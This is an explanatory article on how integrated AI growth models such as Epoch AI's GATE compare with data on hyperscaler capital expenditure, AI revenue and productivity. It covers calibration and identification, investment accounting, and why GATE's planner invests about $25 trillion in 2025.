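# Testing AI growth models against investment, revenue and productivity data

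## What are integrated AI growth models, and what counts as fitting the data?

An integrated AI growth model is a mathematical model of the economy in which AI investment, AI capability, automation and economic output determine one another over time. Growth economists had long modelled automation, and AI forecasters had separately modelled the computing power that advanced AI would need. Integrated models combine the two. Investment adds computing power, which lets AI do more work. This raises output, which funds more computing power. Depending on the model's settings, this loop can produce a modest rise in growth or growth many times the historical rate of about 3% a year.

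Until recently there was little to check these models against. Since 2023 there have been real figures for each part of the loop: what companies spend on data centres, what AI developers earn, and how productive the wider economy is. How much a match between a model and these figures means depends largely on which numbers somebody put into the model and which ones it produced.

### One pass through the loop

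In its published default settings, GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion a year and compute spending of $200 billion a year. One dollar buys hardware that performs about 10^18 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a year, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip offered for its price. At that rate, $200 billion would buy hardware that performs 2 × 10^29 operations a year. The real amount is smaller, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand quickly without wasting money (an adjustment cost). About 30% of the existing hardware stock also drops out each year.

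In GATE, better algorithms initially raise software efficiency by 70% a year, so the same chips do about 1.7 times as much useful work a year later. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Some of it goes into training, which widens the range of tasks that AI can perform. The rest goes into inference, the running of trained systems, and supplies what Epoch AI calls digital workers. The automated task share, which here means the share of labour tasks that AI could perform, starts at 10%. Once training passes a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to this share under the default settings.

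What does automation do to output? Take an economy that spreads its workers evenly over all tasks, and let AI take over a tenth of the tasks with digital workers so cheap that their number is effectively unlimited. Output does not become unlimited, because people still have to do the other nine tenths. GATE combines the tasks with this formula:

labour input = (average over all tasks of [work done on the task]^ρ)^(1/ρ)

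The substitution parameter ρ sets how much the remaining tasks limit total labour input, and its default is −0.65. An unlimited quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tenth of tasks drops out of the average. Labour input is therefore multiplied by 0.9^(1/−0.65), or about 1.18. Labour's weight in output is 0.65, so world output is multiplied by 1.18^0.65, a rise of about 11%, or $12 trillion a year, if the displaced workers stay idle and other capital does not grow. Output rises by about 19% if the workers all move to the remaining tasks.

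In the last step, some of the added output is spent on more compute. Compute spending of $200 billion is about 0.18% of world output. If that share stayed the same, an extra $12 trillion of output would add only about $22 billion a year of compute spending, and the loop would run slowly. For the loop to run fast, either investors must raise the share, spending in anticipation of future output, or AI must speed up AI research itself. How a model determines investment therefore matters a great deal, and the models differ on this.

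### The models

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). In the model, an imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, compute, chip research, software research and ordinary capital to maximize people's benefit from consumption over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how much effective compute each further step of automation requires, so it invests long before the returns arrive and spends far more than companies have.

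The Full Takeoff Model is two years older and has no such planner. Spending instead follows an assumed rule in which investment picks up once people "wake up" to the economic potential of AI, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Automation then speeds up hardware and software research as well as ordinary production. In the simulations in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the median time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them was about three years.

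Davidson's model and GATE are closely related. Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and presented it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. GATE borrows Davidson's idea of a gap in effective compute between the start of serious automation and its completion, as well as an estimate of the returns to hardware research. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed models would be.

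In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from what the largest technology companies spend and infer how big a jump in AI productivity would make that spending worthwhile. Their model has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, and firms add capital until the expected return on the last unit just covers its user cost, which is the required return plus depreciation. Outside investors supply as much capital as firms want at a given return, so output never limits investment and the model includes only part of the loop.

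*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for when a loop of this kind feeds itself, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.8%. The strength of that loop is the product of the two elasticities, 0.4. The paper's basic model has one other loop, the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one, progress accelerates even with no growth in researchers or chips.

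Cunningham and colleagues build on a framework by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, also from 2026, that adds the economic loops from capability to output to compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) places this line of work within growth theory and describes it as treating AI as one sector in an economy-wide loop. Cunningham and colleagues' tentative calibration, however, covers only the research loop, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each one-point rise in an index of AI capability, and estimate that the actual gain is about 9% and probably rising.

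### Calibration, held-out tests and identification

Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values so that chosen outputs match observed figures or outside estimates. It is a legitimate step, and models of this kind cannot run without it, but it is a mistake to later count the match as a success.

The clearest example is GATE's starting compute investment of $200 billion a year. According to the appendix to *GATE*, major AI firms were spending on the order of $50 billion a quarter in 2024, and Epoch AI "loosely" assumed four times that for the year. Because Epoch AI took the figure from 2024 spending, it would match that spending even if every equation in GATE were wrong.

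Other inputs are harder to spot. Epoch AI set the initial automated task share by solving for the value that makes compute spending in the model match computing's actual share of world output, so GATE gets that share right at the start by construction. It worked out the productivity of research from existing growth rates, 27.5% a year for hardware efficiency and 70% for software. Wachter and Wachter choose the size of their productivity jump to match capital expenditure from 2024 to 2027, which means that this spending cannot also test their model. (Much of it had not happened when they published in June 2026. The 2026 figures were mostly company forecasts, and the 2027 figures were the authors' estimates.)

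A held-out test compares a model's predictions with data that weren't used to set its parameters. For GATE, the held-out data include compute investment from 2025 onwards, the size of the largest training run and the growth of gross world product. The planner's first decision about how much to invest can turn out wrong, unlike the $200 billion, which is a separate number. For Davidson's model, the held-out data begin in mid-2023. For Wachter and Wachter, they include the later output of the AI sector and its effect on GDP.

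A model may pass a held-out test even if one of its parameters is not identified, meaning that many values of the parameter fit the available data equally well. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI developers earn $100 billion in a year. Their revenue is the value that AI creates multiplied by the capture share, the fraction of that value that developers and owners receive. A value of $200 billion and a capture share of one half give $100 billion, but so do a value of $1 trillion and a capture share of one tenth. Researchers have to measure one of the two separately, because each additional year of revenue data is again a product of two unknowns.

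GATE's equation for software research is an example of this. One parameter, λ, sets how strongly progress responds to research effort, and another, φ, sets how fast further progress gets harder. The historical evidence mostly constrains the ratio λ/φ, which Epoch AI takes to be about 1.25 for software. A λ of 0.4 for human research effort then implies a φ of 0.32. But 0.8 and 0.64 have the same ratio, and if research effort grows steadily, both pairs eventually produce the same rate of progress. If research effort suddenly doubles, however, progress speeds up by 32% at first under the lower pair and by 74% under the higher one. A model can therefore fit past data well without establishing how progress would respond to a research boom.

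Choosing the right data can sometimes avoid the problem. In Wachter and Wachter's model, an AI firm's desired capital depends on its productivity and its user cost, neither of which outsiders observe directly. But if the user cost is the same before and after the productivity jump, it cancels out of the ratio of new capital to old. If expectations of further jumps are also unchanged, researchers can calculate the size of the jump from that ratio without knowing the required return.

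### Where each data series touches the loop

Capital expenditure belongs to the first step. Managers order data centres for customers they expect to have. Wachter and Wachter say their method recovers the productivity boom that managers believe in but cannot establish that the boom has happened. A bubble would look the same in the accounts, and so would a race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market.

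Weak productivity alongside heavy investment does not refute the optimists either. The Federal Reserve (2026) points out that general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, typically attract high investment before anyone can measure a gain in productivity. At this stage, an AI boom that will succeed could look much like one that will collapse. In the same note, the Federal Reserve warns that capital expenditure by the hyperscalers, the few companies that own most large data centres, includes spending unrelated to AI, so its level is harder to interpret than its trend.

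Developer revenue enters at a later stage, when customers pay for AI's work. It measures current spending on existing systems, so it depends less on expectations about 2030. It is still a poor measure of AI's total value unless we know what share of that value developers capture. Revenue also drives a smaller feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their model can mean the revenue of a single AI company, which buys more chips as it grows. They regard this loop as already running, and it can run without a visible change in GDP.

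Productivity data reflect AI's effects only after firms buy a system and rearrange their work around it, which may happen some time after the system can do the task. Davidson counts a task as one that AI "could readily" automate if the change would be profitable and organisations could make it within a year once they treated it as a priority. The model also ignores delays in deployment. The world could therefore reach 20% automation in Davidson's sense while the national accounts showed much less.

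GATE assumes constant total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. All of AI's effect on output in the model comes from added digital labour. Published TFP figures therefore have to be translated before they can be compared with anything in GATE.

### A fair test of a conditional model

In the documentation for GATE's interactive version, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's structure and parameter values, not as a forecast of what it expects from AI. It recommends GATE for studying the broad dynamics of automation and calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". In the launch post, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI also advises against reading the results as precise predictions and calls the default level of investment unrealistic. The program that searches for the planner's best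 plan can fail for some settings, so Epoch AI suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

GATE can still be tested despite this warning, although it would be unfair to score its investment path as a failed Epoch AI prediction. In a conditional forecast, a certain result follows if certain assumptions hold. If the calculation is sound and the result does not occur, at least one of the assumptions is false, and it is useful to find out which. The candidates in GATE include a planner who acts for everyone, perfect foresight about automation, and software that can replace people in every task without needing robots.

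The opposite danger is a model flexible enough to fit any data. GATE allows the training compute required for full automation to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a factor of a hundred million, and its range for the productivity of hardware research spans a factor of a million. With ranges this wide, someone trying to match one data series will probably find settings that work. Matching capital expenditure, revenue and productivity together with a single set of parameters is much harder, because a change that improves the fit to one usually worsens the fit to the others. Qualitative results should be judged just as strictly. Almost anyone in 2025 would have predicted that AI investment would rise, so a model deserves little credit for predicting it.

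Market prices would allow earlier tests, since interest rates and wages respond to what people expect. GATE has no markets, so it produces neither. Epoch AI lists a version with market prices among its priorities for future work, partly to allow earlier validation. Until that version exists, tests of GATE have to rely on quantities, and investment is the first of these to move.

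## How much has been invested in AI since 2023, and which figure should a model match?

Capital expenditure (capex) by the five hyperscalers rose from $150 billion in 2023 to $381 billion in 2025, and will probably reach about $800 billion in 2026. No company reports "AI investment" as such, so researchers use these totals instead. But the totals include Amazon's warehouses and exclude data centres that other companies build. Estimates of AI investment in 2025 range from about $270 billion to about $500 billion, depending on how researchers correct for these problems.

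### What the hyperscalers spent

Wachter and Wachter compiled the series below from company filings. Their 2026 forecasts date from before June. They based the 2027 estimates on contracts, lease commitments and capacity targets, because no company had issued formal guidance for that year. The table also gives the latest company guidance for 2026, from September and October. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

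| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (latest guidance) | 2027 (June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) | 105 |
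| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 800 | 1,090 |

Capex rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The 98% rise in the June forecast for 2026 is less reliable. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover fiscal years ending in June, but its current guidance covers the calendar year. If the forecast of $175 billion for Microsoft is also a calendar-year figure, the increase from $65 billion reflects eighteen months of growth rather than twelve.

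*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spenders (all but Oracle) had more than $210 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance adds up to $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion in the June forecasts. Only Microsoft's figure has fallen, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Lower capex doesn't always mean lower expectations, since Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Oracle's guidance of $90–95 billion, from *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026), covers the fiscal year ending in May 2027, so only part of it belongs to 2026.

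For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. In early November, the investment bank Jefferies put analysts' consensus for the four largest spenders at $1.04 trillion, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Wachter and Wachter's estimate for the same four was $985 billion. With Oracle, the total would be about $1.14 trillion. However, Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause.

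### From capex to AI investment

Amazon, the largest spender, also runs a delivery network. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. That share is a poor guide to current spending because it counts warehouses from years ago and leaves out data-centre buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex, or about 65%, by Fitzgerald's count. The cloud division hosts ordinary websites and databases as well as AI.

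One rough correction is to assume that the five companies would have kept spending $150 billion a year without an AI boom. Subtracting this baseline leaves $76 billion in 2024, $231 billion in 2025 and about $650 billion in 2026. It changes the growth rate even more than the level, since AI investment triples in 2025 while total capex rises by 69%. The correction is rough because some of the earlier spending was already for AI and the ordinary cloud business would probably have kept growing. Wachter and Wachter subtract no baseline and treat all $155 billion of 2022 capex as AI investment before the boom. They acknowledge that the productivity jump they infer would be larger if some of that spending was not for AI.

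A measure of computing power should also exclude spending on buildings and power equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives a similar split for a rack of recent Nvidia chips, which costs about $4.5 million to install, roughly two thirds of it for the rack itself. In GATE, a dollar buys about as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100 chips alone. Converting all capex at that rate would overstate the computing power installed by about half.

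How long the hardware lasts also matters. GATE assumes that about 30% of it is retired each year, which leaves about a quarter after four years. Alphabet generally depreciates its servers over six years. Oracle told analysts on a call in September that it had renewed or resold all its expiring contracts for AI chips at 20% above the original prices, although most of the chips were at least four years old, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the call. Those prices were set during a shortage and may not last, but for now they suggest that companies keep old chips in use for longer than GATE assumes.

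A company that leases a data centre may report little or no capex while its landlord builds it. Soto and colleagues warn that headline figures could therefore increasingly understate AI investment. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $152 billion of such leases and other obligations.

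The companies also account for leases differently. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Meta adds only the principal it repays on such leases. For Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, Wachter and Wachter use cash purchases. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spenders had capex of about $250 billion in 2024, while Wachter and Wachter's table gives $219 billion for the same four. Differences in lease accounting and fiscal years probably explain much of the gap.

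The table omits the AI developer xAI and four specialist data-centre companies, or "neoclouds" (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), which together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter say that adding these amounts would not count anything twice, because hyperscalers record payments to neoclouds as operating expenses. Oracle's capex also leaves out chips that its customers supply. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts that it says require no further capital from the company.

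The market-research firm TrendForce includes four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) alongside the five American ones. It forecasts that the nine will spend $957 billion on capex in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The gap between TrendForce's total and the five-company total more than doubles between 2026 and 2027, so TrendForce is probably also more optimistic about the American companies than other analysts are.

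Subtracting the $150 billion baseline from the five-company total for 2025, then adding spending by xAI and the neoclouds, gives a low estimate of about $270 billion. Adding the same spending to the roughly $465 billion that TrendForce's figures imply for 2025 gives a high estimate of about $500 billion. For 2026, the same steps give a range of roughly $700 billion to $1 trillion, if xAI and the neoclouds spend as much as they did in 2025.

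A model of worldwide AI investment should be compared with these ranges, not with a single company total. Differences in definition could by themselves explain a 30% error in a model's investment path, but not a tenfold error. GATE's starting value for 2025, $200 billion, is below even the low estimate, which is expected because Epoch AI took it from 2024 spending.

All these amounts are in current dollars. Wachter and Wachter treat them as constant-price figures because they expect total inflation of only 8–12% from 2024 to 2027. For computing power, however, the price of chips matters more than general inflation. The cost of a given amount of chip performance has fallen steeply in recent years, so computing power has grown faster than spending. But memory has recently become much more expensive. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that consumer memory prices rose by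 more than 170% in a year, and TrendForce expects higher component costs to raise the price of AI servers in 2027. Some of the growth in capex therefore pays for higher prices rather than more hardware.

### Capex as a share of GDP

Wachter and Wachter divide the five companies' capex by US GDP. The share rises from 0.6% in 2022 to 0.8% in 2024, 1.2% in 2025 and a forecast 2.4% in 2026, and they estimate 3.4% for 2027. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. As a share of US private fixed investment, the five companies' capex rises from 3.3% in 2022 to almost 14% in 2026.

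These ratios compare global spending with a national economy, as Wachter and Wachter point out. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If half of the spending were also there, US spending in 2026 would be about 1.2% of GDP, still below the telecommunications peak.

GATE models the world economy, so capex should be divided by gross world product when compared with it. Capex of $800 billion is about 0.7% of the $110 trillion that GATE starts with. That share is much smaller than 2.4%, but four times GATE's initial 0.18%.

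### Official US statistics

Two official series measure spending inside the United States regardless of who owns the data centre, so they include leased buildings and exclude those abroad. One, from the Census Bureau, tracks the monthly value of private data-centre construction. Companies construct the buildings before installing computers, so this series is an early indicator of demand for computing. However, it excludes servers, which make up most of the cost.

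The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts servers in its quarterly figures for investment in computers and peripheral equipment. After inflation, this investment grew at annualized rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, for a total rise of nearly 50% in nine months. The series leaves out buildings and includes ordinary office computers. Economists can estimate the AI portion by extending the pre-2023 trend and attributing investment above it to AI, but Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable as other trends affect the data.

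The official figures may also be too low. Carpinelli and colleagues note that statisticians might misclassify AI servers as intermediate inputs, which businesses use up in production, rather than as long-lived equipment. Rapid changes in the price and performance of chips also make real investment harder to measure.

Neither series can be used as a measure of world AI investment, but both are useful for checking company totals. For example, if capex kept rising while construction levelled off, Soto and colleagues would suspect a supply constraint or a shift in spending towards software and running costs.

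### Why capex adds less to GDP than its size suggests

GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers assembled in Mexico, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so US GDP does not change. This matters a lot for AI because much of the manufacturing and assembly of servers happens abroad, even when an American company designed the chips. US imports of servers in the first nine months of 2025 were almost double those of a year earlier.

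Carpinelli and colleagues calculated how much investment in information-processing equipment and software added to annualized US growth in 2025. In the first quarter it added more than one percentage point before subtracting imports. Net of imports, it added almost 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. They put the average contribution at around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures suggest nearer 15%. Consumer spending added more than technology investment in every quarter.

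Estimates that ignore imports are much higher. Wells writes that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues quote the same percentage from the economist Jason Furman, but as AI investment's share of the increase in demand, part of which foreign producers met.

Soto and colleagues use a slightly different method in their note. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Some imported computers go to households and so aren't part of investment, so they subtract only a fraction of the imports. That fraction is capital goods' share of total imports of capital and consumer goods. If the United States imported $600 billion of capital goods and $400 billion of consumer goods, for instance, they would subtract 60% of computer imports. Because the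 fraction is based on all capital and consumer goods rather than computers alone, it may be too low when most of the imported computers are servers.

With this method, AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but the net effect varied considerably between quarters as imports surged and fell. The categories are also broad, since power facilities serve factories and homes as well as data centres, and much software has nothing to do with AI.

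Comparing a model with US growth during the build-out requires this kind of adjustment. Comparing GATE with world output does not, because a server that the United States imports counts as another country's production.

### From retained earnings to debt

Until recently, the large technology companies paid for almost all their capex out of retained earnings. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, dates the change to late 2025, when capex began to exceed cash from operations and the companies raised over $100 billion of new debt. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, according to Wells.

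Fitzgerald's figures suggest a more gradual change. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was still $209 billion in the year to September 2025, then fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. Oracle's was minus $5.4 billion in the quarter to August 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The New York Federal Reserve's post may cover a different group from Fitzgerald's four, since it also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the major AI firms.

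Some borrowing never appears on a hyperscaler's balance sheet. In 2025, Meta negotiated a $29 billion data-centre expansion with $26 billion of debt. It also owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. Much of the construction will therefore happen before Meta's lease payments begin.

Capex reflects what managers expect AI to earn. When companies borrow the money, they have to convince lenders as well. But bondholders get no share of the extra profits from an AI boom and only need the borrower to stay solvent. Alphabet's advertising business might keep it solvent even if its data centres lost money, so a successful Alphabet bond issue is weak evidence of what lenders expect AI to earn. Loans to a company with few other sources of income are stronger evidence. One example is xAI's plan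 to borrow up to $12.5 billion towards a $20 billion purchase of Nvidia chips.

Debt also makes capex depend on credit markets, whereas Wachter and Wachter assume that financing adjusts without friction. Jefferies reported in its November note that investors were demanding markedly more compensation for corporate default risk and had become less willing to fund AI projects. If this continues, capex could fall even if managers' expectations for AI stay the same. If companies instead keep spending at higher interest rates, the same capex implies that they expect higher returns. Telling these cases apart requires data on borrowing costs as well as total capex.

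Long contracts create a delay between a change in managers' beliefs and a change in spending. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, including energy and inventory. Part of its 2027 capex will reflect what its managers believed when they signed those contracts.

### Which series to use for which variable

The table pairs the main investment variables in the models with the closest observed series.

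| Model variable | Closest observed series | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI compute (GATE and Davidson's model) | Capex of the five hyperscalers | Too high because of non-AI spending and buildings; too low because of leases and missing companies |
| Compute spending as a share of world output (GATE) | The same capex divided by gross world product | As above; dividing by US GDP makes the share about 3.5 times too high |
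| AI-sector investment before the boom (Wachter and Wachter) | Hyperscaler capex in 2022 | Too high, because part of it was not for AI |
| AI-sector investment during the boom (Wachter and Wachter) | Hyperscaler capex from 2024 to 2027 | Too high because of non-AI spending; too low because of leases and missing companies; unknown for 2027, which is an estimate |
| New computing hardware (GATE) | US investment in computers and peripheral equipment | Too low for the world; probably too high for AI within the United States |
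| Share of hardware retired each year (GATE) | Depreciation over six years, about 17% a year | Unclear, because accounting lives may differ from actual use |

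## Why does Epoch AI's GATE model call for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025?

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's default settings give AI investment of about $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of gross world product. Estimates of actual AI investment that year range from about $270 billion to $500 billion, so GATE's figure is 50 to 90 times the actual one. If the $25 trillion includes research on chips and software, the actual figure should include it too. Epoch AI estimates that this research costs about $105 billion a year, and adding it would lower the ratio to between 40 and 70.

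The March 2025 launch post for *GATE* gave a figure of about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, slightly below the one Potlogea and Ho gave in June. Epoch AI estimates that the world saves about 27% of its output, so at either figure GATE's planner would put into AI most of what the world normally invests in everything.

### What the planner maximizes

The planner looks for the spending path that makes this sum as large as possible:

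total benefit = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t. The discount rate β, 5% a year by default, makes later consumption count for less. Population growth n, 0.25% a year, slightly offsets this because more people are alive to consume. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At 1.45, once a person's consumption has doubled, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to them as it was before.

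These settings don't make the planner unusually patient. In models of this type, an investment is worthwhile only if its annual return is at least β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows by 3% a year, the planner needs a return of a little over 9%. If AI raises that growth to 20%, the planner needs 34%, because people in the future will be much richer and will benefit less from extra money. The planner therefore invests $25 trillion only if the expected returns are extremely high.

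Each year, the planner's five uses of output have to add up to the total:

world output = consumption + computing hardware + chip research + software research + other capital

Every dollar invested in AI therefore comes out of consumption or ordinary capital such as factories and housing. The launch post describes resources moving from ordinary capital into data centres and chip factories. The planner also decides how to split computing power between training AI systems and running them.

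Davidson's earlier model used fixed spending rules instead of these choices. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?* that the fixed rules led to decisions that looked very unreasonable under extreme settings, so Epoch AI replaced them with the kind of optimization economists normally use.

No formula gives the best plan, so a computer program searches for it. The program chooses five values for each of 160 years and keeps adjusting these 800 numbers in whatever direction raises the total benefit. According to the *GATE* paper, it also solves a much simpler version of the problem as a check. If the simple plan does better than the full one, the search has gone wrong. A numerical error is therefore unlikely to explain the $25 trillion, especially as the 20% published in March is similar in size.

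### What hardware costs in a hurry

The stock of computing hardware changes each year according to a simple rule:

change in stock = new hardware − 0.3 × existing stock

The cost of the new hardware is more complicated, because GATE includes an adjustment cost. Let V be what the existing stock would cost at current prices, and let x be the new hardware added in a year as a fraction of that stock. Then:

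total spending = V × [(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a)

The timescale a is 2 years and the exponent χ is 4. When x is tiny, spending is close to V times x, so almost nothing is lost, but the losses grow quickly as x rises. If the existing stock would cost $100 billion, adding $30 billion worth of hardware, just enough to replace what drops out in a year, costs $69 billion. Adding $100 billion worth costs $1 trillion, so 90% of the money is lost.

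At the planner's level of spending, each dollar buys even less hardware. $25 trillion is 125 times GATE's starting figure of $200 billion. If $200 billion just covered the replacement of old hardware, spending all $25 trillion on hardware would add only about seven times as much as the $200 billion did. GATE treats the rest of the spending as wasted resources, but in a real chip shortage much of it would become profit for chip makers.

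A planner might accept such high costs partly because waiting can raise them. If we ignore depreciation and falling prices, quadrupling the existing stock in a single year costs 300V. Doubling it this year and again next year costs 10V and then 20V, a tenth as much in total. A planner who knows that the world will need a huge stock of hardware in the 2030s therefore has good reason to start immediately.

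Steep adjustment costs reduce the amount of hardware worth buying but raise the price of each unit, so they could either increase or decrease total spending.

The table gives the main defaults on the investment side and what Epoch AI based them on.

| Setting | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending at the start | $200 billion a year | Spending by major AI firms in 2024 |
| Chip research at the start | $100 billion a year | Intel's research budget, scaled up to about 100 firms |
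| Software research at the start | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |
| Adjustment-cost exponent χ | 4 | Judgement that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 2 |
| Adjustment timescale a | 2 years | 635 chip-factory projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production |
| Hardware lost each year | 30% | Failures among 18,688 chips in the Titan supercomputer from 2012 to 2019 |
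| Discount rate β | 5% | Published recommendations of 3–7% |
| Value of extra consumption η | 1.45 | Studies of how households shift consumption over time |

Some of these assumptions have better support than others. The chips in Titan lasted about 2.8 years on average, which implies a loss of 36% a year rather than 30%, but those installed later lasted longer. The figure for software research covers salaries but not the computing power used in experiments. The exponent strongly affects the cost of rapid expansion, and Epoch AI chose it without an estimate from data. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of the formulas.

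### Why the planner spends before AI earns anything

Most of the early spending has no immediate payoff. In GATE's default settings, full automation requires a training run of about 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, and the largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25. The share of tasks that are automated stays at 10% until AI capability reaches the equivalent of a run of about 10^30.6. Using more compute when running AI systems can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about 300. Even with the full reduction, the largest run has to grow more than 200-fold before AI can automate any new tasks.

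The model's planner invests this much because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that full automation would let AI capture much of this, so spending huge sums now to bring automation forward could make economic sense. They cite a similar calculation in a 2024 Epoch AI report on the limits to AI scaling. Using a figure of $60 trillion, the report argues that capturing even a fraction of that would justify investing trillions, and suggests that earlier automation could be worth a substantial part of world output.

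A rough calculation shows how this could lead to roughly $25 trillion. Erdil says that GATE's default settings give full automation in perhaps 10 to 15 years. At a discount rate of 5%, $50 trillion received in 10 years is worth $31 trillion today, and $50 trillion received in 15 years is worth $24 trillion. Bringing full automation forward by a year could thus be worth about as much as the planner spends on AI in 2025. At the 9% return that the planner needs when consumption grows normally, the range is roughly $13 trillion to $20 trillion. The close match at 5% is partly luck, because GATE doesn't calculate the benefit this way and the planner has to keep investing after 2025.

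Wages are also only a proxy for the planner's gain. If AI replaced workers and did only what they had done, income would move from workers to the owners of AI, and the planner, who adds up everyone's consumption, would gain nothing. The gain comes from having more labour than before. Once AI can do every task, adding enough digital workers to double the world's labour input would raise output by 57%, or about $63 trillion a year, and the planner could then double labour input again.

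Better software strengthens the case for buying early because, unlike a new chip design, it also improves the chips already in use. In GATE, software initially improves by 70% a year while 30% of hardware drops out, so a batch of chips supplies more effective compute after a year than it did when new. Waiting a year would let each dollar buy 27.5% more computing power, but apparently that isn't enough to make the planner wait.

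The $25 trillion figure depends on the model's planner having perfect foresight and counting the benefits to everyone. A technology company deciding whether to build a data centre has to guess whether the technology will work and whether a rival will get there first. It also captures only a share of any value that results.

### What happened when the researchers added frictions

GATE has optional settings that make the planner behave more like a real investor. One, the "R&D wedge", reflects how a company's discoveries also benefit its competitors. With the wedge set to 10, the planner counts only a tenth of each dollar of research spending when it estimates how much progress that spending will buy. The permitted range is 2 to 20 and the default is 8, so 10 is a fairly strong setting. Potlogea and Ho found that this setting barely changed the model's investment figure for 2025.

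They conclude that spillovers to other companies don't seem to be the full explanation. That may be right, but the test is narrow. In GATE, ten times the research spending speeds up progress by only 38%, so counting a tenth of the money lowers expected progress by only 28%. More importantly, the wedge applies only to research and leaves the return on computing hardware unchanged, although a company that builds a data centre also fails to capture much of the value that its customers get from it. Applying a wedge to hardware as well might have made a much bigger difference.

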